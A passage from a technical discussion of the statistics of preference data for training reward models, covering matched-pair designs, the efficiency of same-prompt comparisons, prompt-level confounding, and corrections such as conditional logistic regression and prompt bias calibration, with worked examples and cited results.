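A developer could instead group answers by the prompt's topic or difficulty and balance A and B within each group. Bai (2022), in *Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared all designs in which an experimenter sorts subjects into groups using characteristics known in advance, treats a random half of each group, and estimates the effect as the difference between the treated and untreated means. Bai proved that the most precise design always consists of pairs. The experimenter forms them by calculating the expected sum of each subject's treated and untreated outcomes, ranking the subjects by that sum, and pairing neighbours.

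The main step of the proof is to show that random assignment within a group is a random mixture of paired designs. For example, choosing two of four subjects at random for treatment is equivalent to randomly picking one of the three ways to split the four into pairs, then tossing a coin within each pair. The same holds for larger groups. The mean squared error of a mixture is the average over its components, so it cannot be lower than that of the best paired design.

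For a given set of pairs, Bai's formulas imply that the avoidable part of the variance is

(1/4P²) Σ (g₁ − g₂)²

where g₁ and g₂ are the expected sums for the two members of a pair. Two answers to the same prompt have the same known characteristics before anyone writes them, so g₁ = g₂ and this term is zero. No other grouping based on the prompts can improve on that. The result applies when the developer controls which answer is of which kind, for instance by instructing a language model to include an example in one of them.

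Bai also used data from ten published economics trials to simulate pairing by baseline outcome. Compared with the trials' original designs, pairing reduced the mean squared error by 24% on average and by 56% in some cases. The average reduction corresponds to a relative efficiency of about 1.3, close to the figure for HelpSteer. The estimated standard errors fell by less, 10% on average and 34% at most.

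An unmatched design can recover some of this precision in the analysis, by predicting each prompt's average rating, a(x), and subtracting the prediction. According to *On the Efficiency of Finely Stratified Experiments* (2023), designs with very small groups, including matched pairs, achieve without adjustment the precision that other designs achieve only with it. The benefit of adjustment depends on how predictable a(x) is. If predictions explain a fraction R² of the variance in a(x), the relative efficiency of matching over the adjusted design is (1 − R²ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.26, an adjustment with R² = 0.5 reduces the relative efficiency of matching from 1.35 to 1.18. Hasanaliyev and colleagues explained 22 to 59% of the variance in reward models' average scores from the prompt alone, so 0.5 is not unreasonable, though human averages may be harder to predict.

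### Estimating the effect of a feature

So far every pair has contained one A and one B. Most preference data are different, because the two responses are independent samples from a language model and may or may not differ in the respect that matters. Let z be a feature of a response, such as its length or whether it contains an example, and suppose that each unit of z adds β to the rating:

h = a(x) + βz + remainder

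Here σ² and ρ describe the part of the rating that z does not explain. We also assume that z is unrelated to a(x), since otherwise the unpaired estimate is biased as well as noisy.

With N unpaired ratings on N prompts, ordinary regression estimates β with variance σ²/(NV), where V is the variance of z. With N/2 pairs, the developer regresses the gap in rating on the gap in z. The noise in each rating gap has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the squared gaps in z add up to (N/2)D², where D² is their mean. The variance of the estimate is the first divided by the second:

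4σ²(1 − ρ)/(N D²)

At equal numbers of ratings, unpaired variance over paired variance is therefore

D² / (4V(1 − ρ))

A deliberate contrast puts one response with the feature and one without it in every pair. For a yes-or-no feature coded 1 and 0, D² is 1 and V is 1/4, so the ratio is 1/(1 − ρ), as in the two-group case. Two random draws differ less. The expected squared difference between two independent draws is 2V, which gives

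1 / (2(1 − ρ))

At HelpSteer's ρ of 0.26 the ratio is 0.68, so pairing makes the estimate of β less precise. Pairing would break even if half the variance in ratings lay between prompts. It loses precision because subtraction removes variation in z along with a(x). If annotators rate two long answers to one prompt higher than two short answers to another, the difference between the prompts is evidence about length, but subtracting within each pair removes it. With random draws, on average half the variation in z lies between pairs, and an analysis of differences discards that half.

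A mixed model is a regression that treats a(x) as random variation with a known or estimated variance, so it can use the pair averages as well as the gaps. For random draws, the gap in one pair contributes information V/(σ²(1 − ρ)) about β, where information means the reciprocal of the variance that the evidence would give on its own. The average of the pair contributes V/(σ²(1 + ρ)). Two unpaired ratings contribute 2V/σ². Adding the first two and dividing by the third gives

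1 / (1 − ρ²)

| ρ | Deliberate contrast | Random draws, differences only | Random draws, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.26 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.65 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

The mixed model recovers the loss, but at ρ = 0.26 the remaining gain from random pairs is only 7%. The mixed model also relies on the pair averages, which bring a(x) back into the estimate, along with any bias from prompts where z is unusually common.

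For many features, two responses to the same prompt are more alike than responses to different prompts. For example, most answers to a request for a short definition are short. Let λ be the correlation between the z values of the two responses in a pair. Then D² = 2V(1 − λ), and the same algebra gives (1 − λ)/(2(1 − ρ)) for an analysis of differences and (1 − λρ)/(1 − ρ²) for the mixed model. If the feature is unrelated to the prompt and the responses are drawn at random, λ = 0. A deliberate contrast has λ = −1, and both expressions reduce to 1/(1 − ρ), because every pair has the same average z and the averages therefore add no information.

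In the HelpSteer training data, the between-prompt share is 0.46 for verbosity ratings and 0.24 for helpfulness ratings. If verbosity were unrelated to a(x), estimating its effect on helpfulness from differences within random pairs would have an efficiency of 0.36 relative to unpaired ratings, and the mixed model would have an efficiency of 0.94. In general, when λ exceeds ρ, a developer can estimate β more precisely by spreading the ratings over more prompts.

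A developer can recover part of the gain from deliberate contrasts by sampling several answers and then choosing which to pair. Suppose the developer samples four answers to each prompt and annotators rate only the longest and the shortest. If lengths are normally distributed with the same mean on every prompt, D² is about 5V, and at ρ = 0.26 the ratio to unpaired ratings of random answers is 1.69. Most of this gain comes from using extreme lengths, and little comes from matching. An unpaired design could also use extremes by rating either the longest or the shortest of four answers to each prompt, and the ratio to that design is only 1.09.

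These calculations all concern one feature, but a reward model has to estimate the effects of very many features, most of which nobody has listed. Comparing responses chosen to differ in length provides little information about the effect of accuracy unless length and accuracy are correlated, whereas randomly drawn responses vary in every feature that the language model itself varies. Deliberate contrasts therefore suit a developer with a specific question, such as whether annotators reward a worked example for its own sake.

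### When annotators choose instead of rating

A side-by-side choice does not record how much better the winner is. Suppose that the reward is θz plus a term shared by all responses to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the first response a winning probability of p = σ(θΔz), where σ( ) is the logistic function and Δz is the difference in z. If y is 1 when the first response wins and 0 otherwise, the log-probability of the label changes with θ at the rate (y − p)Δz. The variance of that rate is the Fisher information, which measures how much one label narrows the estimate of θ:

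I = p(1 − p)(Δz)²

The variance of the estimate is approximately one divided by the sum of I across all comparisons. For several features, (Δz)² becomes the outer product of the vector of differences with itself.

The factor (Δz)² is larger for pairs that differ more in z, as it was with ratings, but p(1 − p) shrinks as the reward gap grows. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to win, 0.20 when their rewards differ by 1, and 0.045 when they differ by 3. If z is the only difference between the responses, the product of the two factors is highest at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A pair with a gap of 5 contributes less information about θ than a pair with a gap of 1, because almost everyone makes the same choice. With ratings, a larger gap keeps adding information until the ratings reach the ends of the scale.

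When annotators choose between responses instead of rating them, the between-prompt share ρ no longer determines the gain by itself, because a choice is a different kind of measurement from the difference of two ratings. Suppose first that the annotator privately forms the same two ratings, with the same normally distributed errors, and reports only which is higher. For small gaps, this keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the difference. The relative efficiency of one choice over two unpaired ratings, with deliberate contrasts, would then be 0.64/(1 − ρ), which is 0.86 at ρ = 0.26 and reaches 1 only at ρ = 0.36. This calculation doesn't consider whether one choice costs as much to collect as two ratings.

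However, a side-by-side judgement has its own error, which could be smaller or larger than the combined error of two separate ratings. An annotator who sees both answers can spot the line where they disagree, but may also favour whichever answer came first or reward a superficial difference that would have gone unnoticed in separate ratings. Landesberg found that GPT-5 chose better by direct comparison than by separate scores, which is evidence that side-by-side error is smaller for one automated judge.

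Side-by-side judgements also cancel the annotator's severity. Some people rarely give a 4, and this habit is part of the error e when different people rate the two responses, but it subtracts out along with a(x) when one person judges both. If severity accounts for a share κ of the rating variance, having one person rate both responses raises the relative efficiency of matched ratings from 1/(1 − ρ) to 1/(1 − ρ − κ). With ρ = 0.26 and an assumed κ of 0.10, it would be 1.56. Severity also cancels when the same annotator rates both responses separately, but this risks the contrast effect that may have affected HelpSteer2.

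### Pairs of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

Statisticians have studied a third arrangement, in which each member of a pair has its own yes-or-no outcome. In preference data, this is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each of two responses to one prompt. Kartsonaki and Cox (2020), in *Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, give each pair its own baseline, α, on the log-odds scale. The log odds are α − θ/2 for one member and α + θ/2 for the other, and the difference between them, θ, is the effect of interest.

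The standard analysis assumes nothing about the baselines and uses only the discordant pairs, those with one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. In a discordant pair, the chance that the second response got the thumbs-up is σ(θ), whatever the value of α. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a discordant pair provides the same kind of evidence as a comparison. Concordant pairs provide none in this analysis, and they may be the majority. If both responses have an 82% chance of a thumbs-up, only 30% of pairs are discordant.

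Discarding most of the pairs looks wasteful, but near θ = 0 it costs nothing relative to an unmatched design. Let p̄ be the overall rate of thumbs-up and ρ the between-prompt share of the thumbs labels themselves. A pair is discordant with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ), so with P pairs the matched estimate of θ has variance

2 / (P p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ))

The unmatched design uses every label, but it estimates the difference in log odds over the whole population of prompts. Averaging over prompts with different baselines shrinks that difference to (1 − ρ)θ. Dividing the estimate by (1 − ρ) to recover θ also divides its variance by (1 − ρ)², so the relative efficiency is again 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ = 0 the two designs are equally efficient, which agrees with Chase (1968), *On the Efficiency of Matched Pairs in Bernoulli Trials*. Imai summarizes Chase's result as showing that matching subjects at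 random loses no power in large samples when comparing two proportions. This is consistent with the 0.50 in the table above for random draws at ρ = 0, because each of Chase's pairs deliberately contrasts a treated subject with an untreated one.

The discarded pairs matter when the effect is large. Kartsonaki and Cox calculated approximate variances for baselines with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. At θ = 0, the matched analysis had a variance 3 to 24% lower than the unmatched one, depending on the average baseline. At θ = 2, where the better response gets the thumbs-up in 88% of discordant pairs, its variance was 8 to 49% higher. At θ = 4, it was two to four times as high. The comparison somewhat favours the unmatched analysis because it treats the spread of baselines as known, and in practice the data would provide little information about it. Still, a developer who expects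 a large difference between two kinds of response gains little by matching thumbs labels and then using only the discordant pairs.

In the same model, the variance from side-by-side choices depends heavily on the error in each choice. For prompts with no baseline differences, a thumbs-up rate of 50% and θ near zero, two thumbs labels for each of P pairs give an estimated θ with variance 8/P. If annotators instead make one choice per pair, following the Bradley-Terry model with the same θ, the variance falls to 4/P. If each choice combines two independent errors as large as those behind the thumbs labels, the variance rises to 9/P. A pilot that collects both kinds of label on the same pairs would show which case is closer to how annotators choose.

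### Pairs that differ very little

Training a reward model by gradient descent gives pairs much the same weights as the information formula. The layer that computes the reward is usually linear in an internal representation of the text, a vector v. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed that the Bradley-Terry loss changes this layer by an amount proportional to

(1 − p_c) × ‖v_c − v_r‖

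where p_c is the predicted chance that the chosen response wins, and v_c and v_r represent the chosen and rejected responses. Averaging the square of this quantity over the two possible labels gives p(1 − p)‖v_c − v_r‖², the Fisher information with the representation as the feature. For the rest of the network the same distance sets an upper limit on the change, under a smoothness assumption.

Xie and colleagues consider it a defect that a pair of responses with similar representations barely changes the reward model, even when the model ranks the pair wrongly. A correct program and a copy with one fatal error form such a pair. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between representations and the smallest updates. Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies the loss on each pair by the average distance divided by that pair's distance. They trained reward models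 from two base models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. NormBT improved results across these settings, with gains of more than 5% on the reasoning pairs.

This seems to conflict with the efficiency theory. If the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward were exactly right, the unweighted loss would already make the best use of a large dataset, and new weights would only add variance. A likely explanation is that the model is wrong about such pairs. It predicts near coin-flips whenever two representations are close, but people who notice the fatal error agree almost unanimously, so the label is far more reliable than the model predicts. The network is also still learning its representation during training, and a pair it cannot yet distinguish may be what it needs to learn the missing feature. The information formula can therefore rank pairs by how much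 they help estimate the effect of a feature the model already represents, but it undervalues pairs that would help the model learn a new one.

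## Finding and removing prompt-level confounding

The formulas for estimating the effect of a response feature assumed that the feature was unrelated to the prompt effect a(x), but the two are often related. Answers to coding questions contain more code blocks than answers to small talk, and if people also rate coding answers higher for other reasons, comparing all responses with and without code mixes the effect of the code blocks with the effect of the prompt. This is prompt-level confounding. Collecting more unpaired ratings reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias.

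### The bias of a pooled slope

In the same model as before, each unit of the feature z adds β to the rating:

h = a(x) + βz + e

Here a(x) is the average rating that responses to x would get with z = 0, and e is uncorrelated with z. A developer who pools ratings from many prompts and regresses h on z estimates Cov(h, z)/Var(z). Substituting for h gives

Cov(h, z) / Var(z) = β + Cov(a, z) / Var(z)

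The bias is the term Cov(a, z)/Var(z). It does not depend on the number of ratings, and it is zero only when the feature is uncorrelated with the prompt effect.

In an invented example, half the prompts are about coding and half are chat. Code blocks appear in 80% of coding responses and 20% of chat responses. Responses without a code block have an average rating of 3.4 on coding prompts and 2.6 on chat prompts, and a code block lowers the rating by 0.1 on either kind of prompt.

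| Prompt | Code block | Share of all responses | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Yes | 40% | 3.3 |
| Coding | No | 10% | 3.4 |
| Chat | Yes | 10% | 2.5 |
| Chat | No | 40% | 2.6 |

Responses with a code block average 3.14 and responses without one average 2.76, so the pooled slope is +0.38. The formula gives the same slope. The prompt effects lie 0.4 either side of their mean and the code rates 0.3 either side of theirs, so Cov(a, z) is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Var(z) is 0.25, so the bias is 0.12 / 0.25 = 0.48, and adding it to the true effect of −0.1 gives 0.38. A developer who relied on the pooled slope would conclude that people like code blocks, when they mildly dislike them.

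Suppose these ratings vary about as much as HelpSteer's. With 1,000 unpaired ratings, the pooled slope has a standard error of about 0.06 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.49. With 100,000 ratings, the interval narrows to 0.37 to 0.39 but still excludes the true slope of −0.1. Taking differences within 500 random pairs also uses 1,000 ratings. The standard error is larger, about 0.09, but the estimates centre on the true slope. Measured by mean squared error (variance plus squared bias), the paired estimate is more accurate once there are more than about 20 ratings. If the bias were only 0.05, the pooled estimate would remain more accurate up to about 1,800 ratings, so slight confounding may not be worth removing from a small dataset.

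*A New View on Panel Econometrics* (2015) describes a pooled slope as a weighted average of the slope within groups and the slope between them. In the example, coding prompts have an average rating 0.74 points higher than chat prompts and a code rate 0.6 higher, so the slope between prompts is 0.74/0.6 ≈ +1.23. This slope gets a weight of 36%, the share of the variance in z that lies between prompts, and the within-prompt slope of −0.1 gets the other 64%.

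Confounding of this kind can be invisible in unpaired data. Chamberlain (1984), in *Panel Data*, gives the example of farmers who hire more labour where the soil is good. An economist who cannot observe the soil will credit labour with part of the soil's effect, and Chamberlain warns that data from a single season may contain no internal evidence of this bias. A developer with one rating per prompt has the same problem, because the regression fits just as well when its slope is wrong.

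The developer can detect the bias by collecting a second response to some of the prompts and comparing the within-pair slope with the pooled slope. If the pooled slope is already precise, about 135 random pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.48. If every pair contained one response with a code block and one without, about 45 such pairs would be enough.

### Taking differences within pairs

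Subtracting one rating from the other within a pair cancels a(x), so regressing the rating gap on the feature gap estimates β without bias, however a(x) and z are related. In the code example, 32% of random pairs contain exactly one response with a code block, and only these pairs provide information about β.

Economists use the same method when they observe a person or a farm in more than one year. When Chamberlain estimated the effect of union bargaining on young men's wages, controlling for each worker's fixed traits reduced his estimate by 40%, because part of the apparent union premium came from differences between the workers.

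The method requires the error in each rating to be unrelated to the features of both responses, a condition Chamberlain calls strict exogeneity. This condition can fail when one annotator rates both responses in sequence. If a code block in one response lowers the rating of the other by γ, the difference between the ratings estimates β + γ. A developer can avoid this problem by giving the two responses to different annotators, but then the difference no longer cancels each annotator's severity.

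Differencing also magnifies the bias from errors in measuring the feature. Chamberlain's formula implies that if a share m of the variance in the measured feature is independent error, the β component of the pooled slope shrinks by a fraction m, and the paired slope shrinks by m/(1 − λ). Here λ is the correlation between the two measured values in a pair, which is 0.46 for HelpSteer's verbosity ratings. If 20% of the variance in those ratings were error, the effect of verbosity would appear 20% too small in a pooled analysis without confounding and 37% too small in a paired one. This problem affects scores from annotators or automated judges, but not lengths counted by a program.

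### Conditioning on the pair total

Subtraction does not work for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, because the effect of the prompt on a probability is not additive. Suppose that a response to prompt x gets a thumbs-up with probability σ(α + θz), where α is the prompt's own baseline, and that the two labels are independent given α. The chances that only the second response or only the first gets a thumbs-up are

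P(only 2) = e^(α + θz₂) / D and P(only 1) = e^(α + θz₁) / D

where D = (1 + e^(α + θz₁))(1 + e^(α + θz₂)) in both cases. Now condition on the pair total by considering only pairs with exactly one thumbs-up:

P(2 has the thumbs-up | one thumbs-up) = e^(α + θz₂) / (e^(α + θz₁) + e^(α + θz₂)) = σ(θ(z₂ − z₁))

The baseline cancels, so the earlier analysis of discordant pairs did not depend on it. Maximizing this probability over those pairs is conditional logistic regression. The formula is Bradley-Terry with θz as the reward, so a developer can fit it with ordinary reward model training. Chamberlain calls the method the analogue of differencing and notes that Georg Rasch used it in his model of intelligence tests, where each person's ability corresponds to the baseline.

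If s of a prompt's n responses got a thumbs-up, the probability that it was a particular set of s responses is proportional to e^(θ × the sum of z over the set). Prompts where all or none of the responses got a thumbs-up contribute nothing to the estimate of θ.

For separate yes-or-no labels, this cancellation depends on the logistic function. Chamberlain (2010) proved that, with free baselines and bounded features, the data determine θ only in the logistic case. Even with unbounded features, only logistic errors allow estimates of θ to improve at the usual rate as the sample grows. When an annotator instead chooses directly between two responses, a baseline that adds equally to both private ratings cancels before the choice, so the Thurstone model, which has normal errors, removes it too.

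### Why a separate intercept doubles the slope

One can keep all the labels by estimating an intercept for each prompt along with θ. This works for numerical ratings, where it gives the same slope as subtracting each prompt's mean, but with two thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels per prompt it makes the estimate of θ twice as large as it should be.

Take a pair in which z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1. If both labels are thumbs-up, the best-fitting α is infinite, and if both are thumbs-down it is minus infinity. Either way the labels are fitted perfectly and provide no evidence about θ. If only one label is a thumbs-up, the best α makes the expected number of thumbs-ups equal to one:

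σ(α) + σ(α + θ) = 1, so α = −θ/2

With that intercept, the probability of a thumbs-up for the second response alone is σ(θ/2)², because σ(α + θ) and 1 − σ(α) both equal σ(θ/2). The probability for the first response alone is σ(−θ/2)². Maximizing the likelihood sets σ(θ/2) equal to the observed share of discordant pairs that favour the second response. Under the true model, that share converges to σ(θ_true), so the estimate of θ converges to 2θ_true.

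If the response with the feature wins 75 of 100 discordant pairs, the correct estimate of the log odds ratio is log 3, or 1.10. Fitting a separate intercept for each prompt doubles this to 2.20, which turns an odds ratio of 3 into 9. Erling Andersen proved this factor of two. Extra prompts don't help, because each one adds another intercept to estimate from two labels. Chamberlain (1980), in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data*, shows that such estimates generally do not approach the true value as the number of groups grows but their size stays fixed, and proposes using the conditional likelihood instead.

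For a reward built from many features, the fit doubles every coefficient, so the ranking of responses to one prompt stays the same. The size of the rewards still matters in policy training, where doubling them has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A reward model has no explicit intercept for each prompt, but a large network that memorizes the baselines of its training prompts could behave similarly.

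### Adjusting for the prompt

Differencing and conditioning don't work when each rating comes from a different prompt. A developer can instead add known features of the prompt, such as its topic, difficulty or length, to the regression. In the code example, adding an indicator for coding prompts recovers the slope of −0.1 exactly, because the prompt effect depends only on the prompt's type.

Adjusting for prompt type removes all of the confounding it causes only if the type is recorded accurately. Suppose an automated classifier labels the type and is right 90% of the time on both coding and chat prompts. Among prompts labelled as coding, one in ten is really chat, and those prompts have both lower ratings and fewer code blocks. After adjusting for the label, the covariance between a(x) and z is 0.043 and the variance of z is 0.192, which leaves a bias of 0.22 and an estimated slope of +0.12.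 The classifier would have to be right more than 96% of the time for the slope to have the correct sign. Real prompts also differ in many ways that a short list of topics doesn't record.

With at least two responses per prompt, the feature itself provides a better control. Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*, replaced the group effect with the group's average of the feature. For preference data the regression is

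h = βz + δz̄ + remainder

where z̄ is the average of z over the responses to the prompt. For numerical ratings with the same number of responses to every prompt, β is then exactly the slope within prompts. The coefficient δ measures how much higher ratings are on prompts where the feature is common, beyond the effect of the feature itself, and Stata, a statistical software company, describes testing δ = 0 as a check for confounding. In the code example with two responses per prompt, β is −0.1 and δ is 0.71. The average of two responses is a rough measure of how often a prompt leads to code, but that roughness affects δ and leaves β correct.

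Modrzejewski and Radzikowski apply a related check to reward models. They regress a response's score on that response's rating and the rating of another response to the same prompt. A positive coefficient on the other rating means the score contains information about the prompt that the response's own rating does not.

For thumbs labels, Mundlak's method uses every label but requires an assumption about how baselines vary around the value that z̄ predicts. This assumption can matter a great deal. Chamberlain studied how young children affect whether married women work, and found a weaker effect with a normal-error model that used this kind of adjustment than with an unadjusted analysis. Conditional logistic regression on the same survey gave a substantially stronger effect than the unadjusted analysis, so the two methods implied opposite directions of bias.

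Correcting a finished reward model for a pooled slope can also introduce an error. If the model's rewards had the slopes in the code example, subtracting 0.38 from the reward of every response with a code block would remove the pooled association. But it would also change the slope within prompts from −0.1 to −0.48, making the penalty for code blocks nearly five times as large among answers to the same question. *One Bias After Another* (2026) criticizes a published length correction on these grounds. That correction reduced the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but selecting the best of 64 responses to the same instruction depends on the correlation within that set, which a pooled correction can miss or overcorrect. The problem was clearer on mathematics questions with checkable answers than on open-ended instructions.

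### What a shared prompt does not remove

Pairing cancels only what the prompt adds equally to both responses. It does not remove the prompt's effect on the size or direction of the gap between them, or separate correlated features such as length and accuracy.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that prompt effects are rarely additive. In its example, the best level of conciseness is higher for a summary than for a piece of creative writing. A single slope estimated from pairs is then an average over prompts, weighted by how much the feature varies within each. If code blocks raised ratings by 0.3 on coding prompts and lowered them by 0.5 on chat, the estimate in the example above would still be −0.1, because z varies equally on both kinds of prompt. If 95% of coding responses had code blocks, z would vary less on coding prompts and the estimate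 would fall to −0.32, even though preferences had not changed. A reward model can learn separate effects because it takes the prompt as input, but only where the data contain enough variation.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also measured how correlated features within a pair affect a reward model. They labelled pairs of UltraFeedback responses using a reward that weighted truthfulness scores by one quarter and instruction-following scores by three quarters, then trained each model on 15,000 comparisons. Each pair has a gap in truthfulness and a gap in instruction following, which are the differences between the two responses' scores. Increasing the correlation between these gaps from 0 to 0.9 reduced accuracy on similar test pairs only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. If the gaps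 are normally distributed, 50% of training pairs conflict in this way at a correlation of 0, but only 14% do at 0.9. The loss of accuracy is a problem of variance, so more data would in principle solve it. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

### When the rater's objective follows the prompt

Confounding by the person who judges the responses is harder to remove. Medical experts ask specialized questions and may also like technical answers, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out. Even if every comparison is between two answers to the same question, the model may learn that specialized questions call for technical answers when it is actually the experts who prefer them. The expert's taste changes the gap between the responses, so subtraction does not cancel it.

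The effect was measured using HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with two parts. In the helpful part, annotators asked for assistance and judged which response was more helpful. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and judged which response was less harmful. The prompt's type therefore predicts the annotator's objective perfectly. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels showing which response in each pair is better under the other objective.

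Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used both sets of labels to build six training sets. Each had 30,000 comparisons, half for each objective. The sets differed in how often the objective matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. The models received the objective as an input but no label for the type of prompt.

The three designs compared all used fixed text representations from Llama-3-8B. The base model took the objective as an additional input. The multihead model computed one shared representation and used a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a network that tried to predict the objective from the shared representation, and trained the representation to make that prediction fail, in order to discard prompt-type information that did not affect preferences. Accuracies are averages over five training runs, and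 random guessing would score 50%.

| Objective matches prompt type in training | Mismatched test pairs: base | Multihead | Adversarial | Matched test pairs: base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 60% | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 70% | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
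| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

As confounding increased, accuracy improved or held steady on data like the original. A developer who tested only on such data would miss the decline on mismatched pairs, where accuracy fell by 5 points for the base model and 10 points for the adversarial model. Adversarial training helped most in the middle of the range, beating the base model by 4.6 points at 80% matching. At 100% matching, the adversarial model did worst of the three models, because no training method can replace comparisons that the dataset lacks.

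Making 3,000 of the 30,000 comparisons mismatched, rather than none, raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.5% to 58.9%, about half of the improvement from removing the correlation entirely. Having annotators judge some prompts by an objective they would not normally apply therefore looks like an easy precaution when planning a dataset.

The experiment is easier than the real problem in one respect, because the models knew each annotator's objective. Most datasets don't record the objective, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring it from short explanations requested from annotators or from their earlier conversations. But the test may also be too severe. The mismatch only matters if the reward model will be used on combinations of prompt and objective missing from its training data, and the mismatched labels in the test were synthetic. Accuracy was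 low even without confounding, which suggests that fixed representations limited all three models.

### Prompt levels that attach to a format

The reward's free level c(x) can also affect the choice between two answers to one prompt, even though it should be the same for both. This can happen because a reward model reads the prompt and response as one text, and nothing forces it to compute the level from the prompt alone. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the level can come to depend on whatever the responses to a prompt have in common, such as their format.

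Suppose that every training prompt asking for a technical article has two technical articles as responses, and every prompt asking for an advertisement has two advertisements. Format never varies within a prompt, so matched comparisons contain no information about its effect. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore does not constrain the difference in score level between the two groups, and technical articles might score much higher. If the network bases the higher scores on the format of the response, a technical article will also score highly when the prompt asks for an advertisement. Policy training can then lead the model to produce technical articles whatever the user asked for.

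Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-2-7b on a dataset with 20 requested formats. When the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the model gave a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15. Their correction, prompt bias calibration, adds a small layer that predicts a level C(x) after the network has read the prompt but before it reads the response. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

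(r(x, y_c) − C(x))² + (r(x, y_r) − C(x))²

They then subtract C(x) from the reward during policy training. With the correction, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the technical article −5.76.

The subtraction cannot have caused that reversal, because it changes both scores equally. The penalty must have changed what the network learned. With r̄ as the mean of the two rewards, the penalty equals

2(r̄ − C(x))² + ½(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))²

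The term in r̄ encourages levels that the prompt predicts. These levels may still depend on the format, because the prompt also predicts the format in these data. The other term penalizes the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. This directly opposes the preference loss and may explain why Wang, Shi and colleagues report lower accuracy with stronger penalties.

Their results are mixed. The correction brought the average scores of different formats closer together. But another published example asked for a journal entry about the night sky. The uncorrected model ranked the technical article last of five formats, and the correction moved it up to third. On a reward-model benchmark, the correction alone reduced accuracy on chat from 89.7% to 74.0% and on hard chat from 41.9% to 34.4%, but raised it by about 3 points on safety and reasoning. A policy trained with the correction scored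 2.98 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 3.09 for ordinary RLHF.

A combined version did better, scoring 3.67. It also discourages correlation between the quality reward and length after subtracting the predicted prompt level from the reward, so it targets the within-prompt association more closely than a pooled correction does. But these tests do not measure how often the policy follows a requested format, which was the original complaint.

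A developer could address the cause more directly by changing the data. For some prompts, they could generate one response in the requested format and one in a different format, keep the content as similar as possible, and ask annotators to choose between them. Format would then vary between responses to the same prompt, and a model that preferred technical articles everywhere would incur a loss on those pairs.

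## Choosing between same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons

Two responses to one prompt can be so alike that annotators choose between them almost at random. A developer can look for more varied responses or compare responses to different prompts. The strongest argument for comparing across prompts, made by Sun and colleagues, is that the labels should be more accurate.

### The theorem on label accuracy

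Their argument assumes that annotators are more likely to label a pair correctly, by favouring the response with the higher true reward, when the gap in true reward is larger. The chance of a correct label is 50% when the rewards are equal and rises towards 100% as the gap grows, as in the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models.

Suppose that the rewards of responses to each prompt follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the prompt. The difference in reward between two responses then centres on zero if they answer the same prompt, and on the difference between the prompts' means if they answer different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that the average absolute gap in reward is therefore at least as large across prompts as within them. If labelling accuracy also rises with this gap at a decreasing rate, cross-prompt labels are on average at least as accurate as same-prompt labels.

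They state this second result for any symmetric distribution with a single peak. But the proof assumes the difference of two draws has the same shape as one draw, which is true of normal distributions but not in general. The result is therefore safest for normal rewards, or for prompts whose rewards all have the same spread.

Suppose a label is correct with probability σ(β|Δ|), where Δ is the reward gap and β is now the annotator's sensitivity to it. Let σ² be the variance of rewards among responses to one prompt. Sun and colleagues report that 67.5% of same-prompt labels are correct when β²σ² = 1 and 77.8% when it is 4. Both figures are about 5 points too low. They match a gap with variance σ², but the gap between two independent responses has variance 2σ², as in the paper's own derivation, which gives 72.5% and 82.8%.

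### Experiments with simulated labels

To test cross-prompt labels, Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model, the gold model, in place of human annotators. They took about 42,000 training prompts from each of the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. Six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning) wrote ten responses to every prompt. A simulated annotator then labelled 40,000 pairs in each design, following the accuracy formula above with β = 1. The conference version of the work, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), reports that this setting makes about 28% of labels wrong on the harmless data and 30% on the helpful data.

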